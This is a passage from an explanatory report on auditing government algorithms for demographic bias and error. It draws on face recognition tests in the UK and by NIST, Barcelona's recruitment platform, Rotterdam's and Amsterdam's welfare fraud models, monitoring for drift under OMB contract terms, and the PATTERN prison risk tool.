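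The two kinds of error also have different causes. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, false negatives depend strongly on the quality of the photo. Poor lighting can make dark-skinned people harder to match, and a badly adjusted camera can do the same to very tall or short people. False positives differ between groups even when the photos are excellent, possibly because the developer trained the algorithm on too few faces from some groups. An agency can reduce false negatives with better cameras, but they won't fix the differences in false positives.

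This agrees with earlier results. In 2022 figures from Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias*, the highest false negative rate in any group was nearly always less than twice the geometric mean for all groups, while the highest false match rate was between 6 and more than 300 times the mean.

The best face recognition algorithms are now very accurate, and the differences between them are small. In August, Singal (2026) reported in *NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening* that the gaps in one-to-many searching were narrowing. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that month that its algorithm had come first in most of the scenarios. Even algorithms in the middle of the field do well. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reported that a one-to-one algorithm ranked 112th among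 more than 350 missed only about 1 percent of true matches at a false match rate of one in a million. An agency should therefore not pay much extra for an algorithm ranked a few places higher.

However, *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reported in September that differences between demographic groups remained, although the leaders in one-to-one matching had changed. According to Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance*, one group's false positive rate is often more than 100 times another's, but the absolute difference is often below 1 percentage point. How much that difference matters depends on the use. If a passport gate wrongly rejects a traveler, they can see an officer, but a false match in a murder investigation can put someone in jail.

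### Operational tests and M-24-18's biometric terms

NIST tests algorithms on stored photos, so it does not test the camera, the lighting or the person holding the phone. When NIST (2021) published a study of face recognition for air travel, Patrick Grother, who works on the evaluation, called cameras "an influential variable" and recommended that officials run further tests with their own equipment.

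The Department of Homeland Security's Science and Technology Directorate tests complete systems at its Maryland Test Facility, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center. This can reveal failures that don't show up in tests on stored photos. For example, if a camera can't get a usable picture of someone in a wheelchair, the algorithm never receives a photo to match. But conditions at a test facility still differ from those at a busy airport.

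M-24-18, OMB's former purchasing memorandum, combined the two kinds of test. OMB advised agencies to begin with laboratory tests of the algorithm and then test the operational version continuously, in conditions as close as possible to real use. Contracts for biometric identification were supposed to cover:

- proof that the system is accurate enough across different groups, based on tests in operational conditions
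- submission of face recognition software to NIST, where practicable
- documents or test results, and the test data where appropriate, so that others can validate the system's performance
- a minimum similarity threshold that the agency can adjust
- minimum quality standards for photos, including those already in the database
- a list of candidates above the threshold, with their scores whenever possible
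- detailed logs of inputs, settings, candidates, scores and their order

The memorandum also told agencies to check that the vendor had not trained the system on unlawfully collected data. Of these terms, the adjustable threshold and the logs matter most for an audit, because without them an auditor may be unable to tell which setting produced a false match or whether a different one would have prevented it.

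### The UK police database

Britain offers the clearest example of why an agency should run its own test. Police forces there use face recognition to search the Police National Database, which has about 19 million photos of people in custody. They make around 25,000 searches a month, according to the *Summary* (2025) from the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing. The Home Office bought the software from the company Cognitec. Police began using it on the database in 2013 and upgraded it in 2021, but the Home Office did not commission this test until the winter of 2023.

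The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, describes the test in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). It placed photos of 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets among about 180,000 real custody photos, with roughly equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women. The volunteers had posed for police-style pictures, phone and camera snapshots, and selfies.

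The laboratory then ran 3,513 searches for volunteers who had a photo in the database and 3,914 for volunteers who did not. With no threshold, the software put the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches, so a vendor could truthfully advertise an accuracy of 99.9 percent.

The results were very different for searches for people who were not in the database. The next table shows the errors at five thresholds. The last five columns give the false positive rate for each group, based on the person in the search photo.

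| Threshold | Missed matches | Everyone | Asian | Black | White | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 8.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 1.0% | 2.7% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 0.04% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 0.5% | 13.1% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 2.4% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 0.2% | 32.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 11.6% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.80, searches for Black women who weren't in the database returned somebody else 9.9 percent of the time, compared with 0.4 percent for Black men. The combined figure for Black people therefore greatly understates the rate for Black women. The test included only 60 Black women, so the standard error is 2.6 points and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 15 percent. Even the low end of that range is far above the rate for white people.

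There is strong evidence that the false positive rate was several percentage points higher for Black people (5.5%) than for white people (0.04%), but only weak evidence for any particular ratio. An auditor should not report that the rate for Black people was about 140 times the rate for white people, even though dividing the two gives that figure. The standard error of the white rate is as large as the rate itself, which suggests that the rate came from one person's photos. One more false match could have halved the ratio.

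A threshold of 0.90 removed the false positives, but the software then missed more people who were in the database. The miss rates again differed between groups, at 13.1 percent for Black people, 8.7 percent for white people and 2.1 percent for Asian people. Such a miss benefits a guilty suspect but not the family of a missing person.

The laboratory did not report which threshold the police used, but the Home Office's *Summary* states that the software finds the right person in over 99 percent of searches at the police setting. In the laboratory's results, that corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower. The Home Office said the problem occurs "in a limited set of circumstances". At a threshold of 0.80, it would have occurred in about a tenth of searches for Black women who weren't in the database, and at 0.75, in more than a third.

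The person at risk from a false positive is usually someone in the database who looks like the person in the search photo and may become a suspect. Most false candidates belong to the same demographic group as the person in the search photo, so the number of people wrongly listed also depends on whom the police search for. The National Physical Laboratory estimated that, at a threshold of 0.70, Black women would make up 37 percent of false top candidates if each group were searched for equally often, and 9 percent if searches were in proportion to arrests. The share for white men would rise from 4 to 29 percent. Police arrest relatively few Black women, which reduces the total number of false matches among them but not the risk of a false match in any single search for a Black woman.

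The Home Office published the findings in December 2025. The Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates the use of personal data, had learned of the bias only the week before, according to its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). It was disappointed because it had been in regular contact with the Home Office and the police about how they used data. The APCC, which represents the elected officials who oversee the police, concluded that the police had been using the technology without adequate safeguards.

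### The replacement algorithm

The Home Office has bought a new algorithm from Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm for Home Office* (2025) reports that, in a test on the same photos, the algorithm made no errors of either kind for any group at any threshold from 3052 to 3981 on Idemia's own scale. This great improvement is a strong reason to replace the old software.

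The test produced no false positives in roughly 3,900 searches for people outside the database, but the true rate could still be above zero. If each search counts as a separate trial, the rule of three puts the false positive rate below about 1 in 1,300. At 25,000 searches a month, that would allow up to 19 false positives a month if nobody the police searched for was in the database. The real limit is higher because the searches involved only 401 people, and the limit for Black women alone is based on 60 people.

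The finding that the new algorithm treats groups equally also depends on the threshold. At a threshold of 7727, the algorithm missed 9.8 percent of Black women and 4.7 percent of Black men, a significant difference, so a police force that chose this setting could not rely on that finding.

The laboratory's definition of "equitable" could also let a system qualify because too few people were tested. A system meets the definition if the differences between groups are absent, inconsequential for the people affected, or not statistically significant. The last criterion is the problem, because a small test can easily miss a real difference. Idemia's algorithm did not qualify this way between 3052 and 3981, where there were no differences. But an agency that copies the definition should also set a minimum number of people to test in each group.

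### Why a good laboratory score may not hold in the field

An agency may be using a different version of the software from the one an outside laboratory tested. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* pointed out that the British police were using version 5.5 of Cognitec's software, from 2020, when the company was already selling version 5.9. NIST had recorded improvements in the newer versions, so its latest results for Cognitec would not have described the software the police were using.

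The database used in practice may also be much larger than the one tested. Here it has 19 million photos, about 105 times as many as the laboratory's 180,000, and each photo is another chance of a false match. Computer Weekly reported that in a 2023 test of a different product, the false match rate rose from 1 in 60,000 with 1,000 photos to 1 in 6,000 with 10,000. If Cognitec's errors grew in the same way, a false positive rate of 0.2 percent at a threshold of 0.85 would become roughly 19 percent on the full database. This is a rough estimate because some algorithms, according to NIST, do not search a database by making separate one-to-one comparisons. Still, the laboratory test can't establish the error rate for the full database.

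The photos in the test were also better than most that police have. The volunteers' faces were in focus, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, while police often work with pictures from security cameras, doorbells and dashboards. In 28 cases where the results looked odd, laboratory staff also helped the software by marking the position of the eyes by hand if necessary and running the search again. Police officers can do this too, but may not when they are busy.

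Some years earlier, two British police forces knew from NIST's tests that their software, from the Japanese company NEC, used a high-performing algorithm. They still commissioned the National Physical Laboratory to learn how it performed in operational use, according to Science & Technology in Policing's *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* (2023). The laboratory has since tested products from Cognitec, Idemia and Corsight with photos of the same 401 volunteers (National Physical Laboratory, 2026). This makes the products easy to compare, but anything unusual about those volunteers affects every result.

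Users may also prefer a setting that makes more errors. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police forces successfully lobbied to keep using a biased system after complaining that a more accurate version gave them fewer potential suspects. Their complaint is understandable, since a stricter setting also loses some real leads. But the false positive rate an evaluator measured at the strict setting no longer applies once police choose a looser one. An agency should therefore write the tested threshold into its policy and require a new test before anyone changes it.

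The Home Office argues that trained staff catch the false matches. An operator compares the faces, an investigating officer checks again, and the police must find other evidence before they act. The laboratory did not test these checks, so its false positive rates do not measure how often police wrongly suspect someone. That could happen much less often than the software returns a false match, but false matches could still lead to serious harm if officers skip the checks. *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026) describes wrongful arrests in which American police treated the software's candidates as probable cause, the legal ground for an arrest, instead of investigating them independently. Measuring the software's errors, however accurately, would not have shown how often officers did this.

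## Auditing the whole decision process

Like police face recognition, most systems that agencies buy are one step in a longer process. At the fictional benefits agency, a clerk enters the claim, the software scores it, a caseworker decides whether to stop the payment, and the claimant may appeal. Testing the model alone would not reveal a typing error, a hurried decision or a confusing appeal form, any of which can cost an honest person their income.

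### Counting who drops out at each stage

An auditor starts by listing the stages in order. For each one, they note who or what makes the decision, which information goes into it and what record it leaves. They then count how many people from each group enter the stage and how many leave it.

In the earlier example, the software flagged 12 percent of honest claimants with a mental illness and 4 percent of other honest claimants. Suppose a caseworker now reads each flagged claim before stopping payment. The auditor's counts might look like this:

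| Honest claimants who… | Mental illness (2,000 people) | Others (7,800 people) | Ratio of the rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| get a flag from the software | 240 (12.0%) | 310 (4.0%) | 3.0 |
| lose their payments after a caseworker's review | 210 (10.5%) | 155 (2.0%) | 5.3 |
| still have no payments after appeals | 189 (9.5%) | 93 (1.2%) | 7.9 |

Someone who tested only the software would report a threefold difference, but by the end of the process it is nearly eightfold. Caseworkers confirmed 88 percent of the wrong flags against people with a mental illness but only half of those against others, and far fewer people with a mental illness got their payments back on appeal. A better model would produce fewer wrong flags but would not change how caseworkers treat the ones that remain.

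Small differences can also compound. If a hiring process has three stages and women's selection rate is 90 percent of men's at each, every stage passes the common 80 percent benchmark, but women's selection rate for the whole process is 73 percent of men's. Differences can cancel out too. If a later stage favors the group that an earlier stage held back, the final selection rates may look equal even though both stages treat the groups differently.

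### Barcelona's seven stages

Galdón-Clavell used this approach to audit Barcelona Activa, the city council's economic development agency. The agency's analysts find candidates for employers by searching TalentClue, a commercial recruitment platform. The audit covered about 497,000 records from September 2017 to September 2022. Each record pairs a candidate with a vacancy, so the same person can appear many times.

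| Stage | What could go wrong | What the agency could not see |
|---|---|---|
| 1. An employer submits a vacancy | The requirements exclude people unnecessarily | Whether anyone had checked the requirements |
| 2. The agency assigns an analyst | One person makes all the agency's later choices | How analysts differ from each other |
| 3. The analyst chooses search terms | Neutral-looking words favor one group | Which words the analyst chose |
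| 4. TalentClue runs the search | Filters include sex and age, and the ranking is secret | Which filters the analyst used, and how the ranking works |
| 5. TalentClue returns profiles | Suitable people are missing | Who was missing |
| 6. The analyst picks a shortlist | Personal judgment, with no set criteria | Why the analyst chose or rejected someone |
| 7. The employer interviews and hires | The employer discriminates | What happened to most people on the shortlist |

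Overall, men and women did about equally well. Women were 51.5 percent of registered candidates and 49.8 percent of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. An auditor who compared only these figures would have reported no problem. But the agency did not systematically collect results from employers at the last stage, so the figure for hires offers limited reassurance.

The shortlisting stage had better records, and there the differences were larger:

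| Groups compared | Shortlisting rates | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men, jobs paying under €15,000 | 9.5% and 9.4% | 1.01 |
| Women and men, €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.4% and 9.5% | 0.786 |
| Women and men, over €24,000 | 6.7% and 8.1% | 0.829 |
| Women and men, full-time jobs | 9.0% and 11.9% | 0.758 |
| Women and men, part-time jobs | 12.1% and 11.7% | 1.032 |
| Women and men aged 46 to 55 | 10.4% and 13.3% | 0.77 |
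| Non-binary candidates and men | 3.5% and 11.9% | 0.295 |
| Candidates from other EU countries and from Spain | 5.8% and 10.3% | 0.565 |

The mid-salary ratio of 0.786 is just below the benchmark, but with this many records the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. The usual significance tests treat every record as independent, so they somewhat overstate the certainty of the result when people appear more than once.

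The evidence on non-binary candidates is much weaker. Their 285 records led to 10 places on shortlists, a rate of 3.5 percent, where the men's rate would have given them 34. If a few people with unusual profiles produced most of those records, they could explain much of the gap. Galdón-Clavell rightly calls the finding indicative. The audit also found that the agency forwarded no non-binary candidates to employers, but this adds little because the agency forwarded only about 0.5 percent of Spanish candidates, and at that rate 285 records would produce one or two.

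One of the figures on candidates from outside the EU must be wrong or mislabeled. The paper gives the group's size as 242 and its forwarding rate as 0.077 percent, but one person out of 242 is already 0.4 percent. The comparison isn't reliable until someone checks it against the data.

Comparing each stage with the next shows roughly where women's share of candidates fell. In real estate and architecture, women were 27.0 percent of the candidates matched to vacancies but 14.6 percent of those on shortlists. Their share also fell significantly in three other sectors, rose in healthcare and did not change significantly in the remaining fifteen.

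Some differences arose before shortlisting. The vacancies matched to women had an average minimum salary €1,147 below those matched to men. The average was lower for women in 15 of 20 sectors, so the gap did not come only from women working in lower-paid fields. A test of shortlisting alone would have missed this gap, because women can be as likely as men to be shortlisted but for lower-paid jobs.

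People over 55 did not appear in the records, although they make up 15.6 percent of the city's labor force. They may never have registered, analysts may have filtered them out, or someone may have removed them when preparing the data. No ratio can reveal this kind of exclusion, and the auditor found it only by comparing the records with official labor statistics.

The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates also shrank, from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to less than 1.3 in 2022. The overall shortlisting rate fell by half over the same period, which would narrow the gap even if nothing else changed. But the gap shrank by more than half, so women's shortlisting rate probably improved relative to men's.

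### What the vendor withheld and what nobody recorded

TalentClue's vendor kept secret its matching method, the weight of each factor and any fairness tests, so the auditor could not tell whether the platform ranked women lower for better-paid jobs or dropped people who described the same skill in different words. The auditor also could not tell whether women clustered in certain sectors because of the platform, the available vacancies or their own preferences.

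Even full disclosure by the vendor would have left large gaps, because the agency kept no record of analysts' search terms or their reasons for rejecting people. If an analyst had set the sex filter to "men", the auditor would not have known. The auditor would have learned more from a log of every search, with the filters used and the profiles returned, than from the ranking formula. The agency could have asked for such a log without requiring the vendor to reveal trade secrets.

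The most serious limitation is that the data didn't include candidates' skills or work experience. If the men matched to mid-salary jobs had more relevant experience, an analyst who ignored sex would still have shortlisted more of them. Galdón-Clavell argues that the gap in full-time jobs can't reflect what candidates want, because analysts do the matching. But the evidence doesn't rule out candidates' preferences. A candidate's profile might state a preference for part-time work, and a chart in the same paper sorts the salary bands by the "role applied to". The paper's limitations section is more cautious and says that the data can't separate these causes.

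Twenty-four percent of the records omitted the candidate's gender. This would not matter much if the gaps were random, but nobody knows whether they were. The data were also about four years old when the audit came out in 2026, so they are weak evidence of how TalentClue or the agency's analysts work now.

The paper recommends that agencies monitor fairness continuously with support from independent providers. Galdón-Clavell's organization, Eticas, sells audits, which is a reason to read that recommendation with some caution, though it doesn't make the ratios wrong. An EU research grant funded the work and limited it to bias and fairness, so the audit did not assess privacy or reliability.

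### Rotterdam's risk model

From 2017 to 2021, the Dutch city of Rotterdam used a model to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by their risk of receiving money they weren't entitled to. The city's draft report, *Rapport project analytics uitkeringsfraude* (2018), names the consulting firm Accenture and a local university of applied sciences as the contractors.

The city tested the model in 2017 with a better design than most agencies use. Investigators examined 151 people with high scores and 101 chosen at random, without knowing who was in which group. They stopped or reclaimed benefits in 40.4 percent of the high-score cases and 30.7 percent of the random ones, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.13). The evidence of a difference was stronger for benefits that the city ended altogether, which happened in 22.5 percent of the high-score cases and 8.9 percent of the random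 ones.

The pilot also exposed problems outside the model. Before the investigations began, staff removed 242 of the 700 people on the project's lists, mostly because the city had already ended or suspended their benefits. This happened partly because an error in the data delivery had left the benefit records six months out of date. Everyone in the high-score group had been investigated before, compared with 31 percent of the random group, so the model may have learned partly whom the city tends to investigate.

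The city called the pilot a success because its criterion was a higher hit rate. A model can meet that criterion even if its wrongful investigations fall much more heavily on some groups than on others.

The city's audit office, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, took up that question in 2021. Under its research handbook, staff should have access to any city document they consider necessary. Its report, *gekleurde technologie* ("colored technology"), found that nobody could trace how the city had settled ethical questions about the model. Recipients could not see what part the model had played when the city called them in. The office also warned that one input, low literacy, could act as a proxy and bias the results. The city accepted all six of the office's recommendations and paused the model that year.

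Journalists later examined the model itself. *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, describes how the newsroom Lighthouse Reports asked dozens of cities for such material. Only Rotterdam gave it this level of access, after nearly two years. The city handed over the source code and eventually the working model. It refused to release the training data for privacy reasons, but later disclosed it by accident in a file of charts. The data contained no names or postcodes.

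Because the journalists had the model and the data, they could change one characteristic at a time. They made two copies of the data, set everyone to male in one and female in the other, left the rest unchanged and ran the model on both. Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to be classed as high-risk. When the journalists changed all the language inputs together, people with poor Dutch were 2.2 times as likely to be classed as high-risk as people with good Dutch.

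This method separates the effect of a characteristic from the effects of whatever tends to accompany it. In the real data, parents were overrepresented in the high-risk group by a factor of about 1.7. When the journalists gave everyone in the data one child and changed nothing else, the factor was only 1.09, so most of the difference came from other things that parents have in common. But the method can create profiles that match very few real people, such as a 65-year-old with a toddler.

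The journalists also found that staff had shaped the scores before an investigator saw them. The model's 315 inputs included caseworkers' opinions of recipients, such as comments on their appearance. Many people had the language code "0", which the city could not explain, and they too were overrepresented in the high-risk group. Age affected the score more than any other input, but the training data contained only 52 people under 27, when a representative sample would have had about 880.

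But the city did not release the investigators' findings for each person, so Braun and colleagues could not show whether the model wrongly flagged some groups more often, only that it flagged them more often. A group with more overpayments would be flagged more often even if the model were equally accurate for every group.

The results also apply only to the version the journalists tested, from 2020 and 2021, because the city retrained the model every year. In the 2017 pilot, women made up 44 percent of the high-score group and 58 percent of the random group, so the early version seems to have scored men higher instead.

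Accounts of why Rotterdam stopped using the model differ. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) credits the journalists' investigation, but the investigation was published in 2023, about two years after the city paused the model. The city told the journalists that its own tests had found bias it could not remove. The city's code included a script for checking whether the model overselected certain groups, but the city confirmed that it had not used the script.

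Rotterdam has since concluded that the Dutch-language inputs were an unacceptable proxy for a migrant background. It also created a public register of algorithms and new rules on who is responsible for them. When the audit office investigated again in 2024, it still found weak internal supervision and more than 60 potentially risky algorithms, according to Gemeente.nu's *Gemeenten worstelen met ethische risico's AI*. The register listed 20 algorithms that September, 8 of them as high-risk.

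### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to avoid Rotterdam's mistakes. Its own staff built Smart Check, a model that would replace the caseworkers who decide which new welfare applications to send to investigators. The city paid the consulting firm Deloitte €35,000 for advice and estimated its other costs at €500,000. The model used 15 inputs, none of which was gender, age or nationality, and it was simple enough for people to see how each input affected the score.

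The city first ran the model on about a year of past applications and had experts investigate the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the error rates for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
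| Wrongly flagged, as a share of applicants with nothing wrong | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of everyone flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was unfair to non-Dutch applicants by the first two measures and to Dutch applicants by the last. When the true rate of faulty applications differs between groups, an imperfect model generally can't satisfy all such measures at once. The city chose to equalize wrongful flags as a share of all applicants because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. The choice was defensible, but it made the problem look smaller. Among applicants who had done nothing wrong, non-Dutch applicants were 1.7 times as likely as Dutch applicants to be flagged, while the city's measure gave a ratio of about 1.3.

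Unusually, the city also measured its caseworkers in the same way. They had the opposite bias, more often wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the data scientists changed how much weight it gave to past cases from different nationalities. The gap between nationalities nearly disappeared, but the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew. The city did not notice because, unlike the journalists, it had not checked for parenthood.

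In 2023 the city used the corrected Smart Check model on nearly 1,600 live applications. The pilot ran from April to July according to the Dutch Algoritmeregister, a public register of government algorithms, or from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports. Smart Check sent more people to investigators than caseworkers had, and was no better at finding faulty applications. The bias had also reversed. Women were now 22 percent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely than others to be wrongly flagged.

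Some of this reversal may be due to chance. If the pilot had covered 800 men and 800 women and wrongly flagged 15 percent of the men and 18.3 percent of the women, a gap at least that large would arise about one time in 13 even if the true error rates were equal. But the city could not rule out discrimination, and the model had failed at its main task. The alderman responsible, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the pilot in November 2023.

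In March 2022, a council of welfare recipients and their advocates told the city to drop the experiment. They argued that an algorithm was disproportionate when only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. Their earlier objections had led the city to remove age and several other inputs, but the council had no power to stop the project.

The journalists got the code and several versions of the model soon after they asked. Data protection law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so they wrote tests, city staff ran them on the real data, and the city sent back totals. *The Limits of Ethical AI* says this arrangement is the first of its kind, as far as Lighthouse Reports knows. The arrangement let the journalists count wrongful flags for each group, which they could not do in Rotterdam. But they had to trust the city's figures, and the city could not exactly reproduce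 its own earlier results. They also received totals for single characteristics only, so they could not check the results for migrant women separately.

### Separating the software from the people

Vendors can object that their software is blamed for other people's decisions in audits like Barcelona's. TalentClue's vendor could say that analysts chose the search terms and the shortlists. The analysts could reply that they saw only the profiles the platform returned, and both could argue that the men had more experience. These claims can't be settled from the Barcelona data, because the auditor had records of the process but no access to the platform.

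The Dutch cases show that an audit can separate some of these effects if it has the right material. Changing one characteristic in Rotterdam's model showed how the software alone treated it, because no caseworker was involved in the test. Rotterdam's random comparison group in 2017 showed how often investigators find something when no model has picked the cases. Amsterdam measured caseworkers and software by the same standard and found that each had its own bias.

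Barcelona Activa could do something similar. It could ask the vendor to rerun stored searches on copies of the profiles with the candidate's sex changed, and check which candidates drop out of the results. It could also give two analysts the same results, hide names and sex from one of them, and compare the shortlists. It would need data on applicants' skills and experience to find out whether differences in these explain the remaining disparity.

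An audit can never completely separate the software's effects from the staff's. When a caseworker in Rotterdam wrote a comment about someone's appearance and the model turned it into a higher score, both contributed to the result, and there is no correct way to divide the responsibility. The agency can see that a group is being disadvantaged and start looking for the reason without an exact division, but it needs to know the cause before it makes the vendor repair the software or retrains its own staff, or it may fix the wrong thing.

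Blaming only the software can also leave human bias unaddressed. After Amsterdam ended its pilot, it went back to relying on the caseworkers whose bias it had measured. The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

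## Monitoring a system in use and acting on faults

A system that did well in every test before launch can still get worse in use, as the Department of Veterans Affairs' suicide-risk model did. Engineers call this drift, a change in performance over time caused by changes in the data, the population or the model. In M-24-18, OMB quoted NIST's warning that AI may need more frequent maintenance because of drift, and told agencies to budget for it.

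The fictional fraud software could drift in several ways. A new online form might leave blank a field that clerks used to fill in. A factory closure could bring in claimants whose work histories are unlike any in the training data. People who commit fraud may work out how to score below 80. The developer might update the model and change everyone's score. Only an update changes the software itself, so a vendor that retested the model every month on the same claims would miss the other three problems.

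### The monitoring cycle

An agency can catch most of these problems by repeating a fixed series of steps. For the fraud software, the work could divide as follows:

| Step | What it involves | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Record a baseline | Save the error rates, the share of claims flagged and the results for each group, with the version number and cutoff | Agency; the vendor supplies the version and settings |
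| Log inputs and outcomes | Keep each score, the data behind it, the caseworker's decision and the result of any appeal | Vendor logs the scores; agency logs decisions and appeals |
| Compare with limits | Check every month whether the figures are within a range chosen in advance | Agency |
| Investigate | Find out whether the model, the claims or the staff changed | Both |
| Correct | Repair the cause and reopen the cases it affected | Vendor repairs the software; agency repairs forms and procedures and repays claimants |
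| Retest | Run the corrected system on closed claims that the vendor has not seen | Agency |
| Resume or stop | Decide whether the system may affect payments again | The official who accepted the risk |

The agency can calculate the limits from the vendor's test, in which the software flagged 7 percent of claims. If the agency scores 2,000 new claims a month, it should expect about 140 flags. The standard deviation is √(2,000 × 0.07 × 0.93), or about 11, so if nothing has changed, nearly every month should fall within three standard deviations of 140, or between 106 and 174 flags. The agency should investigate a month with 210 flags. It should set the limits before launch, because an official who likes the software could otherwise find a reason to treat 210 as normal.

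Counting flags takes little time or money, but the total can stay at 140 while the errors shift from one group to another. The agency therefore also needs limits for each large group and a measure of how many flags are wrong.

Suppose the agency gets 210 flags in March. The investigators would do best to start by rerunning the claims from the baseline test. If the scores differ from the originals, someone has changed the software or its settings. If they match, the cause is probably in the new claims. Here the scores match, and a caseworker notices that most of the extra flagged claims came through the new online form. The form no longer asks for the previous employer's name, and the software treats the blank as suspicious.

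The agency can repair the form within days, but that helps only future claimants. It also has to find everyone who lost payments because of the blank field, which is possible only if the log shows what data the software received. Until the agency has finished, it should pay claimants whose claims it has no other reason to doubt. It should retest the software with different claims from the ones that exposed the fault, since a repair can easily work for those claims and no others.

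### Why outcomes are often missing

After launch, as in testing, the agency usually has to investigate a claim to learn whether it was honest. Suppose a new kind of fraud doubled the number of fraudulent claims among 9,300 unflagged ones from 50 to 100. The number of flags and the share that were correct would stay the same, so the agency's ordinary records would not show the increase.

Random checks of unflagged claims can reveal the increase, but slowly. In 500 checks, investigators would expect to find about three frauds before the change and five after it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In 3,000 checks, which take a year at 250 a month, they would expect 16 before and 32 after, a difference that chance would rarely produce.

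Wrongful suspensions are easier to find because each one leaves a record, but appeals take months and many people never file one. If an agency counts every suspension that isn't appealed as correct, confusing notices will lower its measured error rate because fewer people will respond. The agency should instead have someone investigate a random sample of suspensions, including those that nobody appealed.

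The vendor knows even less about outcomes, which also weakens the European duty on vendors to monitor their products after sale. Without information from the agency, the vendor can monitor only whether the software is running, so the contract should specify what the agency will send back and how often.

### Updates, rollback and incident reports

In M-24-18, OMB turned parts of this cycle into contract terms. They varied a lot in strength, and OMB has since rescinded the memorandum:

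| Term | Force in M-24-18 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agency can monitor and evaluate regularly throughout the contract | Required | Survives, though M-25-21 requires testing during use only periodically and where feasible |
| Vendor monitors performance and fixes unwanted behavior when a set trigger occurs | Agencies should consider it | Vendor owes it only if the contract says so |
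| New version must meet performance standards before the vendor deploys it, or the vendor must roll back if it fails | Agencies should consider it | Vendor owes it only if the contract says so |
| Vendor reports serious incidents within 72 hours, or in a timely manner based on severity | Required, to the greatest extent practicable | Vendor owes it only if the contract says so |
| Agency stops using a system when it can't apply the required safeguards | Required, unless waived | Survives in M-25-21, unless waived |

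The rescission did not remove terms from contracts that agencies had already signed, so an agency that amended its contract in late 2024 may still have a right to a rollback that no one remembers. For large language models, the GSA clause also requires notice of harmful changes and reasonable efforts to let agencies test a successor model.

An agency needs both testing before an update and the ability to roll it back afterward, although OMB presented them as alternatives. Testing alone is not enough because some faults appear only in live use. Rollback is possible only if the vendor kept the old version and it still works with current forms and data. It would not have fixed the blank employer field. Even when the update caused the fault, the agency still has to review the decisions made between the update and the rollback.

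The 72 hours ran from when the vendor reasonably believed that an incident had occurred. OMB let each agency define a serious incident, and its examples included unintended outcomes that directly harm people's rights, disruption of critical infrastructure and loss of life. The vendor of the fraud software would know about a crash or a corrupted file, but it might never hear that an honest person had lost two months of income. The benefits agency could define a serious incident as any single fault that wrongly suspends ten or more claimants, and promise to tell the vendor about such cases within the same 72 hours. OMB also wanted agencies to make it easier, where practicable, for outsiders and the public to report incidents, which is good advice because claimants are often the first to notice them.

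OMB also suggested paying vendors partly for performance. That could encourage wrongful flags if the contract rewards only the amount of fraud found, since a vendor can find more fraud by flagging more people. The contract should also reduce payment as wrongful flags increase.

The duty to stop is the strongest of these terms, but it depends on whether the agency has applied the safeguards, not on the system's error rate. When an agency sets its monthly limits, it should therefore also choose the error rate at which it will stop using the system and decide who can switch it off outside working hours.

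### PATTERN: a tool that the law requires someone to recheck

In the First Step Act of 2018, Congress required the Justice Department to develop a system for assessing federal prisoners, and to review, validate and publicly release it every year. The system's risk tool, PATTERN (the Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs), adds up points for factors such as age, criminal history and misconduct in prison. Men and women have separate versions, each with one score for reoffending in general and one for violent reoffending.

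PATTERN's scores affect how soon people leave prison. Eligible prisoners earn 10 days of credit for every 30 days of approved programs. Those rated minimum or low risk on both scores can earn five more days if their risk does not rise over two assessments.

The National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department's research agency, hires Rhys Hester of Clemson University and Ryan Labrecque of the research organization RTI International as consultants for the reviews. Both work outside the prison system but under contract to the department that runs it, so their reviews are more independent than a check by a colleague but less independent than an audit by someone the department can't choose.

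The fourth review, the National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024), covers 40,293 people who left federal prison between October 2018 and September 2019. It measures accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffended had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who didn't. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Based on each person's last assessment, PATTERN's four scores had AUCs between 0.745 and 0.776. The institute's *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) reported 0.75 to 0.79, so there is little sign of drift.

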